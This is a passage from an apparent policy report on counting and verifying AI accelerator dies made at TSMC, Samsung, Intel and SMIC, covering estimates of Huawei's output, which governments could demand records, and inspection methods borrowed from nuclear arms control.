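| Data center AI dies | Nvidia's main accelerators, and those of AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Nvidia's Groq 3 and some Chinese designs | None publicly confirmed |
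| Main nodes for these dies | 5 nm and 3 nm | 4 nm | – |
| Leading-edge fabs | Taiwan and Arizona | South Korea, with Texas about to start | Mainly Arizona and Oregon, also Ireland and Israel |
| Its own products | None | Phone processors and parts of HBM | Laptop and server CPUs |
| Packaging | Most advanced accelerators | Some chips, and its own HBM | Its own chips, and soon some of Microsoft's |
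| Home government | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |

### Which AI dies does each company make?

TSMC has a virtual monopoly on making Nvidia's main accelerators, according to *삼성 파운드리, 엔비디아 '그록3' 양산…흑자전환 힘 받는다* (서, 2026). It also makes Microsoft's 3 nm Maia 200, and Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft will EMIB von Intel Foundry verwenden* reports that TSMC makes the computing chiplets of its successor, the Maia 300, on a 2 nm process.

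Samsung's largest known accelerator order also comes from Nvidia. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for the technology and core engineers of Groq, a startup that designed chips for running trained AI models. The resulting Groq 3 processor entered full production in August 2026. The Tribune's *Nvidias Groq 3 LPX chip pushes Samsung foundry closer to profitability* (2026) names Samsung as the processor's only manufacturer.

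An inspector who counted Nvidia's dies only at TSMC would miss every Groq 3. An inspector who looked for HBM would miss them too, because the Groq 3 relies on 512 MB of memory built into each die (Tom's Hardware, *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera*, 2026). Each die performs 1,230 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 9,800. That is twice the main US threshold and 62 percent of an H100's performance. Nvidia puts 256 of these dies in a rack, for a total of about 160 H100-equivalents.

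Tesla is Samsung's other prominent AI customer, but it divides its orders between Samsung and TSMC. According to The Korea Herald's *Tesla AI5 milestone boosts Samsung's foundry hopes*, both foundries will make the AI5, and then Samsung will make the AI6 in Texas and TSMC will make an upgraded AI6.5 in Arizona. Samsung finished its version of the AI5 in July 2026 for its 2 nm process (Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*), while TSMC's version uses 3 nm, so the AI5 name covers two different dies.

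The Korea Herald's *Samsung's Taylor fab nears production as Tesla adds third chip order* cites industry estimates that put yields at 50 to 60 percent for Samsung's 2 nm process and 80 to 90 percent for TSMC. If each wafer held the same number of dies, applying TSMC's yield to Samsung's wafers would overestimate the number of working dies by about 50 percent. Inspectors would also have about three times as many failed dies to watch per wafer at Samsung.

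According to the same Korea Herald report, Tesla will use the first AI5s in its AI data centers as well as its robots, so only some of them will count as data center accelerators.

Samsung probably isn't making Tesla's new chips in volume yet. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that the new fab in Taylor, Texas, had started production ahead of schedule. But in November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that trial operations would start in December and mass production in 2027. The November report is more recent and matches the schedule in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (2026), so an inspector in Taylor today would probably find test wafers at most.

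Samsung has Chinese customers too, though the holds of November 2026 stopped some of their shipments. Google and AMD have also considered Samsung, according to *Samsung flooded with foundry inquiries in U.S* (Lee, 2026), but neither has confirmed an accelerator order.

Intel uses its newest process, 18A, for its own laptop and server CPUs, Panther Lake and Clearwater Forest (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). In November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A but didn't name it (Mint, *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*). The volume and the start of mass production are also secret (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). The order could be for an accelerator, but it could just as well be for a CPU or a phone chip.

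### Intel's name on a chip

Intel's own fabs don't always make the dies for the AI accelerators it designs. TSMC made Gaudi 3, Intel's 2024 accelerator, on its 5 nm node. The earlier Data Center GPU Max combined compute dies from TSMC with base dies from Intel's fabs, and Intel packaged them. Intel appears in TSMC's records as an outside customer.

The opposite arrangement, in which Intel packages another company's accelerator, is becoming possible. Microsoft (2026) announced on November 18 that it would use EMIB, Intel's method of linking dies with small silicon bridges, for chips it designs for its Azure cloud service, but didn't say which chips. Hardwareluxx considers the Maia accelerators obvious candidates and stresses that the agreement includes no order for wafers. If Intel packages Maia chips, TSMC and Intel will both have records of the same dies. An inspector who added the two companies'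 totals would count those dies twice unless Intel's records separated dies it made from dies it received.

### When the customer is another division

Because TSMC makes chips only for other companies, nearly every lot in its fabs should match an outside company's purchase order, invoice and payment. The main exceptions are wafers that TSMC runs to develop and test its own processes. If Alder, the invented designer, bought 1,000 wafers and TSMC told inspectors it had bought 900, Alder's accounts would still show 1,000 unless Alder falsified them to match.

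When Intel makes a chip it designed itself, the order comes from inside the company. A product division estimates how many CPUs it will sell and orders the wafers from Intel Foundry, the manufacturing division, which charges it an internal price. The fab still needs a mask set and keeps a lot history, but Intel writes both the order and the bill, and no money leaves the company. An executive with authority over both divisions could make the internal paperwork match a false count, and no other company would have an order or invoice that contradicted it.

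Intel produces mostly for its own divisions. Intel (2026) reported $6.7 billion of Foundry revenue for the third quarter, then subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its divisions from the company's total. *Intel-Aktie zieht an*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, attributes those sales to Foundry. If that is right, outside customers provided about $0.4 billion, or 6 percent of Foundry's revenue.

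Samsung also makes chips for itself. An analyst quoted by Lee describes the Exynos, Samsung's phone processor, as an order from an "in-house client". Samsung's published accounts are less helpful here than Intel's because Samsung doesn't report its foundry's profits and losses separately, as Tom's Hardware points out.

An inspector can partly make up for the missing customer by checking buyers further down the supply chain. Intel sells its CPUs to server and laptop makers, whose purchases should add up to what Intel made, minus scrap and unsold stock. This wouldn't work for chips that the manufacturer kept for its own data centers.

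So far, the weakness affects phone chips and CPUs more than accelerators, since neither company is publicly known to make its own data center accelerator in its own fabs. Intel is preparing a data center accelerator for running AI models, the GPU D-series, which it called "upcoming" in its third-quarter results without naming the fab.

### What Samsung learns from making memory

Samsung is the only one of the three that makes HBM. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory above it. Samsung's foundry makes the base dies for HBM4, the current generation, on its 4 nm node, and The Korea Herald reports that it is developing a 2 nm version for HBM5.

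Anyone counting AI dies by node and destination could mistakenly include these base dies. They come from a leading-edge process and nearly all end up in AI accelerators, but they don't do the AI computing. The Maia 300 has eight HBM4 stacks and therefore eight base dies, so counting base dies as accelerators would make one Maia look like eight or more. An inspector could use the mask sets to tell base dies from accelerator dies, provided that Samsung identified the sets correctly.

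Samsung's memory sales can also help check a count at TSMC. Suppose that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together sold eight million memory stacks for an accelerator model that uses eight, enough for a million accelerators. If TSMC had reported enough good dies for only 800,000, the inspector would ask whether the remaining stacks were in storage or packaged with undeclared dies. Samsung can supply only its own sales figures, so SK Hynix and Micron would also have to cooperate.

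If Samsung made the processor die, supplied the HBM and did the packaging, it could describe the whole package from its own records, while TSMC would need a memory maker's records too. This advantage is mostly in the future, because Samsung's biggest AI product doesn't use HBM, and Nvidia's main accelerators get their dies and most of their packaging from TSMC even when Samsung supplies the memory. Samsung's plans for Taylor include an advanced packaging plant.

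### How much would a count at TSMC alone cover?

Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, gives an estimate of 10,000 wafers a month for the Groq 3 alone. The 90 percent estimate from Scher and colleagues doesn't account for the increase in Groq 3 production in 2026, nor does Koopmanschap and Barten's statement that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic.

TSMC's equivalent number is less certain. Its revenue by node and rough wafer prices suggest that it processes about 500,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. If 10 to 25 percent of them are for AI, the range derived earlier from Epoch AI's figures, TSMC makes 50,000 to 125,000 AI wafers a month. With Samsung at 10,000, TSMC's share of the two companies' total would be 83 to 93 percent.

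TSMC's share of computing power is probably higher, because a Groq 3 die is slower than one of Nvidia's main dies. Each of the B200's two dies scores 18,000, compared with 9,800 for the Groq 3. If all TSMC's AI dies were as fast as the B200's, and each wafer held the same number of working dies at both companies, TSMC would have 90 to 96 percent of the computing power. Including Samsung's smaller AI orders would lower that share a little, and including SMIC's output would lower it further.

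Before the Groq 3, a count at TSMC would have covered nearly all accelerator dies made outside China. That coverage has probably fallen since, even though TSMC's share of total foundry revenue has risen. TrendForce put that share at 64.4 percent in 2024 and 69.9 percent in 2025 (Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026)), then at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026)). Samsung's share fell from 9.4 to 5.9 percent over the same period. These shares cover every kind of chip, so they can move in the opposite direction from the shares of AI dies.

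TSMC's future share depends on how fast both companies grow. By Wang's figures, Groq 3 production will pass 15,000 wafers a month in 2027, and TSMC would have to make 50% more AI wafers to keep its present share, which it may well do. Samsung's Taylor fab could have a larger effect, because its goal is around 50,000 wafers a month, which equals the low estimate for all of TSMC's AI production. But much of that capacity would go to chips for Tesla's cars and robots, and Samsung has missed its schedule at Taylor before.

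### Which government can ask for the records?

A government can most easily demand records from fabs on its territory and from companies based there. Taiwan's government has both advantages with TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, but many of the newer fabs are outside their owner's home country.

| Fab | Country by location | Country by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | United States | Taiwan |
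| TSMC in Japan (planned for 3 nm) | Japan | Taiwan |
| Samsung in Texas | United States | South Korea |
| Intel in Arizona | United States | United States |
| Intel in Ireland | Ireland | United States |

If Taiwan required reports from every fab on its soil and the United States required them from every American chipmaker, neither total would include the dies TSMC makes in Arizona. If the two governments swapped rules, both totals would include them. Members of an agreement would all have to use the same rule, based on either the fab's location or the chipmaker's nationality, and record where each die was made.

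Taiwan's "N-2" rule requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay two generations behind its newest processes (Zuhair, in *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking*). AI dies can still be made abroad, because accelerators such as Blackwell, which TSMC already makes in Arizona, often use older nodes. TSMC also plans packaging plants in Arizona, but until they open, accelerator wafers made there generally have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so the American records would end with that shipment.

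The United States has the longest legal reach. Its export rules already require TSMC and Samsung to report to BIS on some chips they make in Asia, and it can also put direct pressure on the two companies' American subsidiaries. The US government has owned about 10 percent of Intel since 2025, but that stake doesn't automatically give it access to production records.

Foundries have resisted broad requests before. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for data on their orders, stocks and customers. The request was voluntary, but the department hinted that it might compel companies that refused. TSMC responded but said it had left out its customers' confidential data, which is what an inspector would need most. Taiwan and South Korea also restrict exports of core chipmaking technology, so a foundry there might need its government's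 permission to hand over full lot histories, which contain process settings.

A country can also acquire a leading-edge fab without TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, produced working 2 nm trial transistors in 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. Its fab belongs on the list to monitor, though it adds practically nothing to today's count. If inspectors registered its mask sets from the first commercial order, they would avoid reconstructing years of past production, which they would have to do at the older foundries.

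## How well can SMIC's output of AI dies be known?

No government outside China can order SMIC to hand over its production records, so outsiders have to estimate its output from leaks, imports and dismantled products. Published estimates of Huawei's accelerators for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000, and SMIC's share of the dies inside them is even less certain.

### What SMIC makes at 7 nm

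SMIC makes its most advanced chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength than EUV light. A single DUV exposure can't print lines fine enough for a 7 nm chip, so SMIC uses several exposures with different masks to form one layer. This method, called multipatterning, takes more machine time and adds chances for error. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can make 7 nm-class chips, and that export rules still allowed them into China, including into some SMIC plants.

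Epoch AI estimates that N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the 3 nm process used for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

Huawei is SMIC's main AI customer. Its 910C accelerator has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies because large ones yield poorly at SMIC. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, also depends on SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes how many others compete for the same production lines.

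SMIC publishes very little that helps to count these dies. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had added capacity for 50,000 300 mm wafers a month during 2025 and planned to add about 40,000 more by the end of 2026. MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026) repeats those figures and includes a guess that the total is 350,000 to 420,000 wafers a month. Zhao's numbers cover every node, and most of SMIC's wafers are for older, cheaper chips. TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from 7 nm, but SMIC does not, so its 7 nm lines could double in size without a noticeable change in its accounts.

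### The public estimates

The lowest of the well-known figures came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. At a House subcommittee hearing on June 12, 2025 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025), he said Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He warned Congress not to take comfort in the number, and he didn't explain in his published remarks how BIS reached it. His prepared statement a year later (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026) contained no new estimate.

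Bloomberg reported higher numbers from people familiar with Huawei's plans, in an article that Gulf News also ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. RTHK (2026) reported a plan for the 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950. Analysts' estimates for 2025 are higher still, including one from the Japanese bank Mizuho, cited in Saleem's *Mizuho*.

| Source | Period | Estimate | What it counts | Method |
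|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend chips Huawei could produce | Not explained |
| Gulf News | 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs for sale or Huawei's own use | Unnamed insiders |
| Gulf News | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Ascend dies, including stock | Insiders, using Huawei's yield estimates |
| Saleem | 2025 | Over 700,000 | 910-series accelerators sold | Mizuho analyst, assuming 30 percent yield |
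| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Accelerators shipped | SemiAnalysis's supply model |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Accelerators produced | Model that draws on other analysts |
| CSIS | Before 2025 | Over 2 million | Chips allegedly obtained from TSMC, none from SMIC | Not explained |
| Gulf News | 2026 | 1.6 million | Ascend dies, including stock | Insiders, using Huawei's yield estimates |
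| RTHK | 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs Huawei plans to ship | Two insiders |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators produced | Supply of memory |

Not all the estimates in the table are independent. Epoch's total for 2026 includes the 750,000 950PRs from the press reports, so half of that total depends on what insiders told reporters. Epoch also notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report, but that report describes Huawei's plans rather than measured output.

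The rows cover only Huawei. 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* gives a Goldman Sachs estimate of 142,000 Cambricon accelerators in 2025 and Cambricon's plan for 500,000 in 2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different units. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies for 2026 were to go into 700,000 accelerators: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. The number of dies in the new chip is also uncertain. Bloomberg's sources said four, while Epoch describes the Ascend 950 as having two computing dies beside what look like separate connection dies. Bloomberg's sources may have counted both kinds.

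By Epoch's figures, the 1.5 million accelerators have the same computing power as 880,000 H100s. The 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM account for about 120,000 of those H100 equivalents.

The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo cause a larger problem. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These accelerators contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in total. If a fifth of packages failed in assembly, as Epoch assumes, Huawei used at most 2.8 million dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million from TSMC, so it could have built every accelerator it shipped in those two years without any dies from SMIC.

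SemiAnalysis doesn't think that happened. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, about 2.5 million dies in all, many of which would be stored because Huawei lacked the HBM to use them. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, SemiAnalysis thought SMIC might make 1.2 million dies in the last quarter alone. Bloomberg's sources put Huawei's dies for the whole year at 1 million or fewer, including those already in stock. Patel and colleagues call Kessler's figure of 200,000 accelerators far too low, and they may well be right. But if Kessler meant only accelerators with newly made SMIC dies, shipments of 805,000 don't contradict him.

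This difficulty should shrink from 2026 onward. The Ascend 950 uses dies designed for SMIC's N+3 process, so TSMC's leftover dies can't go into it. Epoch's estimate includes 1.07 million 950s, which need at least 2.1 million computing dies from SMIC. That is more than the 1.6 million dies of all kinds in Huawei's reported plan.

### From wafers to finished accelerators

An outsider could also estimate die output from the number of wafers, but estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives fewer than 20,000 for all of China two months later. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since some counts of "advanced" capacity include everything up to 22 nm.

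If SMIC processes 45,000 wafers a month and 20 percent of them carry 910C dies, that makes 108,000 910C wafers a year. Each holds about 80 gross dies of 665 square millimeters, or 8.6 million in total. If 30 percent work, as Mizuho assumed, SMIC has 2.6 million good dies, enough for 1.3 million two-die packages. If a fifth of those packages are lost in assembly, about 1.04 million accelerators remain.

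The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers per month | 45,000 | 20,000 to 50,000 | 460,000 to 1.15 million |
| Share of wafers for Ascend | 20% | 5 to 44% | 260,000 to 2.3 million |
| Dies that work | 30% | 18 to 50% | 620,000 to 1.7 million |
| Packages that survive assembly | 80% | 70 to 95% | 910,000 to 1.2 million |

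The share of wafers used for AI dies matters most, and SMIC could change it faster than any other factor. The range comes from Patel and colleagues, who consider scenarios from single-digit percentages up to 20,000 wafers a month. They wrote that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly low share in 2025 because Huawei's phone processors, which are made on the same lines, made better business sense. Other Chinese phone makers buy chips made at TSMC, so SMIC could switch wafers from phone processors to AI dies without causing a phone shortage in China.

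Outsiders can use phone sales as a partial check. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor measures 137 square millimeters, so a wafer holds about 460 of them. If 70 percent of them work, an illustrative figure from Epoch, making 40 million phones a year takes about 10,000 wafers a month. That would be over half of Nikkei's capacity figure but less than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. The remaining wafers would still include those used for CPUs, network chips and other designers' accelerators.

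An outsider also has to know which accelerator the wafers are for. At the same defect density, switching the whole order to the 950's smaller dies would raise the result from 1.04 million accelerators to about 3 million.

None of these totals accounts for a memory shortage. SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and it dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for the most demanding AI work. Huawei then released the 950PR, which probably uses one of these slower kinds. The supply of one kind of memory is a useful upper limit on accelerator output only as long as designers keep using that kind.

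### What outsiders can observe

Teardowns are the strongest evidence of where a die was made. A laboratory opens the package, photographs each die, and cuts through it to measure the transistors and wiring, whose dimensions differ between TSMC's process and SMIC's. The reported teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* attributes the work to TechInsights and adds that both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. A teardown can't identify the intermediaries who bought the parts.

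Estimating a proportion also takes many teardowns. If a laboratory opened 20 randomly chosen 910Cs and found only TSMC dies, up to 14 percent of all 910Cs could still contain SMIC dies, at 95 percent confidence. A real sample wouldn't be random, because Huawei keeps some accelerators for its own cloud unit and possibly for state projects, and laboratories can't buy those.

Equipment imports show how much a fab might be able to make. If a DUV scanner makes 120,000 exposures a month and each 7 nm wafer needs 40, fifteen scanners could support 45,000 wafers a month. Trade records could reveal the fifteen scanners, but the same machines also print 28 nm chips, and SMIC may be keeping some in storage. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to buy years' worth of equipment before new controls take effect. Sales by Chinese toolmakers wouldn't appear in import data.

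Satellite images can help date an expansion by showing a new fab and its cooling plant under construction. A fab's chemical purchases give a rough check on its total wafer output. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that SMIC still buys chemicals that only foreign companies make. Governments outside China could therefore track part of SMIC's purchases by adding up those companies' deliveries to it.

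Buyers' spending is another check on the figure of 1.5 million accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* bases its $12 billion figure for 2026 on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Dividing that by 1.5 million gives an average of $8,000 per accelerator, while Epoch assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM. Unless the 950PR is much cheaper or Huawei keeps many accelerators for itself, 1.5 million is too high.

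### Fabs outside SMIC

Even a perfect count of SMIC's AI dies might soon miss much of China's output. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that SMIC still did all of Huawei's high-volume production within China, but that Huawei was building its own fabs and staffing them with its own employees. It estimated that Huawei had spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some reports suggested that these fabs could outproduce SMIC within a year.

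Later reports are more cautious about who owns the new fabs. Tom's Hardware describes two plants dedicated to Huawei whose ownership is unclear and which could exceed SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. Reuters, citing Nikkei, lists the Chinese foundry Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers among the companies expanding or hoping to start production at 7 nm or even 5 nm. None of these reports establishes how many AI dies the new fabs make now.

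A fab owned by Huawei would be harder to audit than SMIC because no outside customer would hold matching records, as with the chips Intel makes for itself. Huawei could also keep the accelerators for its own data centers, leaving no buyers to ask.

### Would China let inspectors in?

China has good reasons to refuse. SMIC's lot histories would show which foreign machines it uses and how well they perform, and the United States could use that information to tighten its export controls. American officials could tell from the yields alone whether the existing controls are working. Chinese regulators are also wary of tracking. CSIS reports that they summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely, and that Nvidia denied the claims.

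A production cap could also lock in China's disadvantage. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a treaty froze both countries' output at that year's levels, China would give up its chance to catch up.

China is unlikely to open SMIC's records to inspectors just to help enforce American export rules, but it might do so under a reciprocal treaty that also bound American companies. Chinese inspectors would see the records of the foundries that supply Nvidia, and a cap that restricted the larger producer most would narrow the gap between the two sides. The United States could also offer to relax its controls on HBM, which Beijing requested in trade talks, according to Patel and colleagues. The two sides could limit inspections to wafer counts, mask sets and test results, leaving out the process settings that SMIC most wants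 to protect.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking chips from the fab is technically sufficient to control new production, with production halted as a last resort at any fab that can't be tracked. They explicitly leave sovereignty out of that judgment. The Taiwanese government could order a halt at TSMC, but only the Chinese government could order one at SMIC. Foreign suppliers could still slow SMIC's production by withholding chemicals, spare parts and repairs.

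## Can outsiders check a foundry's count without taking its word?

A foundry could hide dies by removing their lots from its lot histories, wafer maps and scrap logs before inspectors arrived. The remaining counts of dies made, shipped and scrapped would still add up, so inspectors need some evidence produced by someone other than the foundry.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed list of such evidence. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, reviewed how states have checked one another's compliance with nuclear agreements. In an appendix, he worked out how inspectors could adapt those methods to AI chips. He calls the result "not a policy suggestion". It is meant to show that inspectors could check reliably using mainly methods that governments have already accepted for nuclear sites.

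### Four ways to falsify a count

The first three rows of this table follow Baker's appendix. The fourth concerns the chip records that Naci Cankaya wants TSMC to protect.

| What makes the count false | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| A declared production line makes more than the foundry reports | Sensors on machines, purchase records for materials, monitored exits |
| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Inspections, checks of building plans, purchase records for machines and materials, monitored exits |
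| A whole fab is undeclared | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Someone alters correct records later | A published fingerprint of the original records |

A foundry could also report the right number of wafers but misreport what some of them contain, as in the earlier example of a fab that replaces 300 of its monthly phone wafers with H100 wafers. Most of the checks in the table would miss this because the fab's purchases and wafer shipments wouldn't change.

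### Counting at the machine

Baker suggests "in-line instrumentation" on chipmaking machines but doesn't give a design. One option would be a counter on each lithography machine that records which mask is loaded and how many wafers the machine exposes with it.

Suppose Alder's accelerator needs 60 masks and the foundry declares 1,000 wafers. Each mask's count should then be about 1,000. If engineers reprint a bad layer on 30 wafers, that layer's mask will have a count of 1,030, which is innocent. If all 60 masks have counts of 1,100, the foundry has made 100 wafers that it didn't report. If wafers break partway through, the early masks will have higher counts than the late ones, and the difference should match the scrap log.

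Such counters could also detect the phone fab's 300 swapped wafers, but only if every mask carries the right code. A foundry could put a phone chip's code on an accelerator mask, so inspectors would have to compare some masks with the designs the foundry declared for them.

Purchase records are easier to get, because they come from other companies, but they are much less precise. Every wafer starts as a blank silicon disc, and a handful of companies supply nearly all the blanks. Suppose a fab reports 30,000 production wafers a month, buys 36,000 blanks, and says it used the other 6,000 to test its machines, which is normal. If 300 of those were really H100 wafers, the fab would have hidden about 19,000 gross dies by overstating its use of test wafers by about 5 percent, and an outsider would have no reason to object. Purchase records might expose a fab that hid a quarter of its output, but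 wouldn't reveal a 1 percent discrepancy like this one.

Monitoring a foundry's exits poses a different problem because wafers are small. The inspectors at missile plants could ignore small vehicles, but a box of 25 H100 wafers holds about 1,575 gross dies in a little over three kilograms of silicon. Foundry inspectors would have to check cartons and bags as well as trucks. They could then compare the number of wafers that left with the number the machine counters recorded as finished.

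Baker judges that the most reliable combination of these layers, which includes the machine sensors, could catch any given violation with a probability of at least 90 percent. He is judging equipment that nobody has yet built for this purpose, so the number deserves less weight than the list of methods.

His cost estimate also depends on the sensors. He finds that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, relative to the world economy, but he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production. At a large nuclear plant, a full inventory check can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and plants tend to shut down for it. For the fab in the earlier example, which writes off $4 billion of machines a year, a two-week stop would waste about $150 million of machine time. Some unfinished wafers would also spoil, because certain steps have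 to follow one another within hours.

The number of visits is a smaller obstacle. By Baker's count, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, so visiting all of these fabs monthly would take fewer than 1,000 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 2,900 field inspections a year.

### Hidden machines and hidden fabs

Inspectors can look for undeclared machines by comparing a fab's building plans with the building. They measure the rooms, look for space that isn't on the plans, and return after any construction work. Nuclear inspectors call this design information verification.

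EUV machines would be hard to hide. Each is about the size of a bus, and ASML builds, installs and services all of them, so inspectors could match ASML's customer list against the machines on the factory floor. Older DUV machines are easier to hide because three companies make them and there is a second-hand market. Where there are few suppliers, Baker would also consider cameras and monitored exits at their sites.

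Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose using a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could have made. Like the capacity ceilings discussed earlier, this maximum would be far too high to reveal a few hundred extra wafers. It would be more useful for spotting a fab whose purchases were too large for its declared machines. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capacity as the obvious way to evade a fab inspection.

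Iraq is the standard example of what inspectors can miss when they check only what a government declares. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, and found the declared nuclear material in place. Meanwhile Iraq was running an undeclared program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The program's full extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Baker writes that Iraq "nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections".

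The inspectors did not fail at counting declared nuclear material. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq did plan to do so after it invaded Kuwait, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. If chip inspections worked equally well at declared fabs, a determined government would likewise probably cheat somewhere else.

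Iraq's program led governments to strengthen the system. Under a newer kind of agreement, the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can much more easily investigate places that a state hasn't declared, but it still has to learn where to look. Baker counts four countries in which the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had the Security Council's special powers. Its ordinary procedures prompted none of the four investigations, although almost all the cases were in countries where the Additional Protocol was not in force.

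Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. This record is encouraging, but it would not include an undiscovered weapons program.

A leading-edge fab should be easier to find than an enrichment plant, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that making frontier AI chips in secret fabs will remain impractical for the next few years. The more likely problem is a large fab that is visible in satellite images but whose government won't let inspectors in. Inspections of suspicious sites help only if the treaty lets inspectors demand them and the government complies, which is uncertain at best for SMIC and the fabs linked to Huawei.

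### What the feasibility ratings mean

Scher and Thiergart rate dozens of verification measures for feasibility and estimate how long each would take to design and put in place. Three of the ratings bear directly on fabs:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Using intelligence to find unregistered chip plants | High | Under 1 year |
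| Tracking raw materials and component parts | Medium | 1 to 3 years |

The first row includes cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews as well as visits. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether any materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, but among all the major powers, so they don't measure how likely governments are to agree. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A year also seems short for inspectors to learn a process with more than 1,400 steps.

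Wasil and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that the expertise for fab inspections exists, but that someone still has to decide what standards inspectors should enforce. They consider such inspections expensive, intrusive and a threat to intellectual property, and they doubt that inspectors without highly specialized knowledge would notice a violation. Their main precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors tour a plant, draw up a plan, inspect the equipment and review the records. This is a good precedent for access, because chemical plants have trade secrets too. It is weaker for counting, because a chemical inspector mostly checks whether a plant makes something forbidden, while a chip inspector has to count how many dies of a legal product the fab made.

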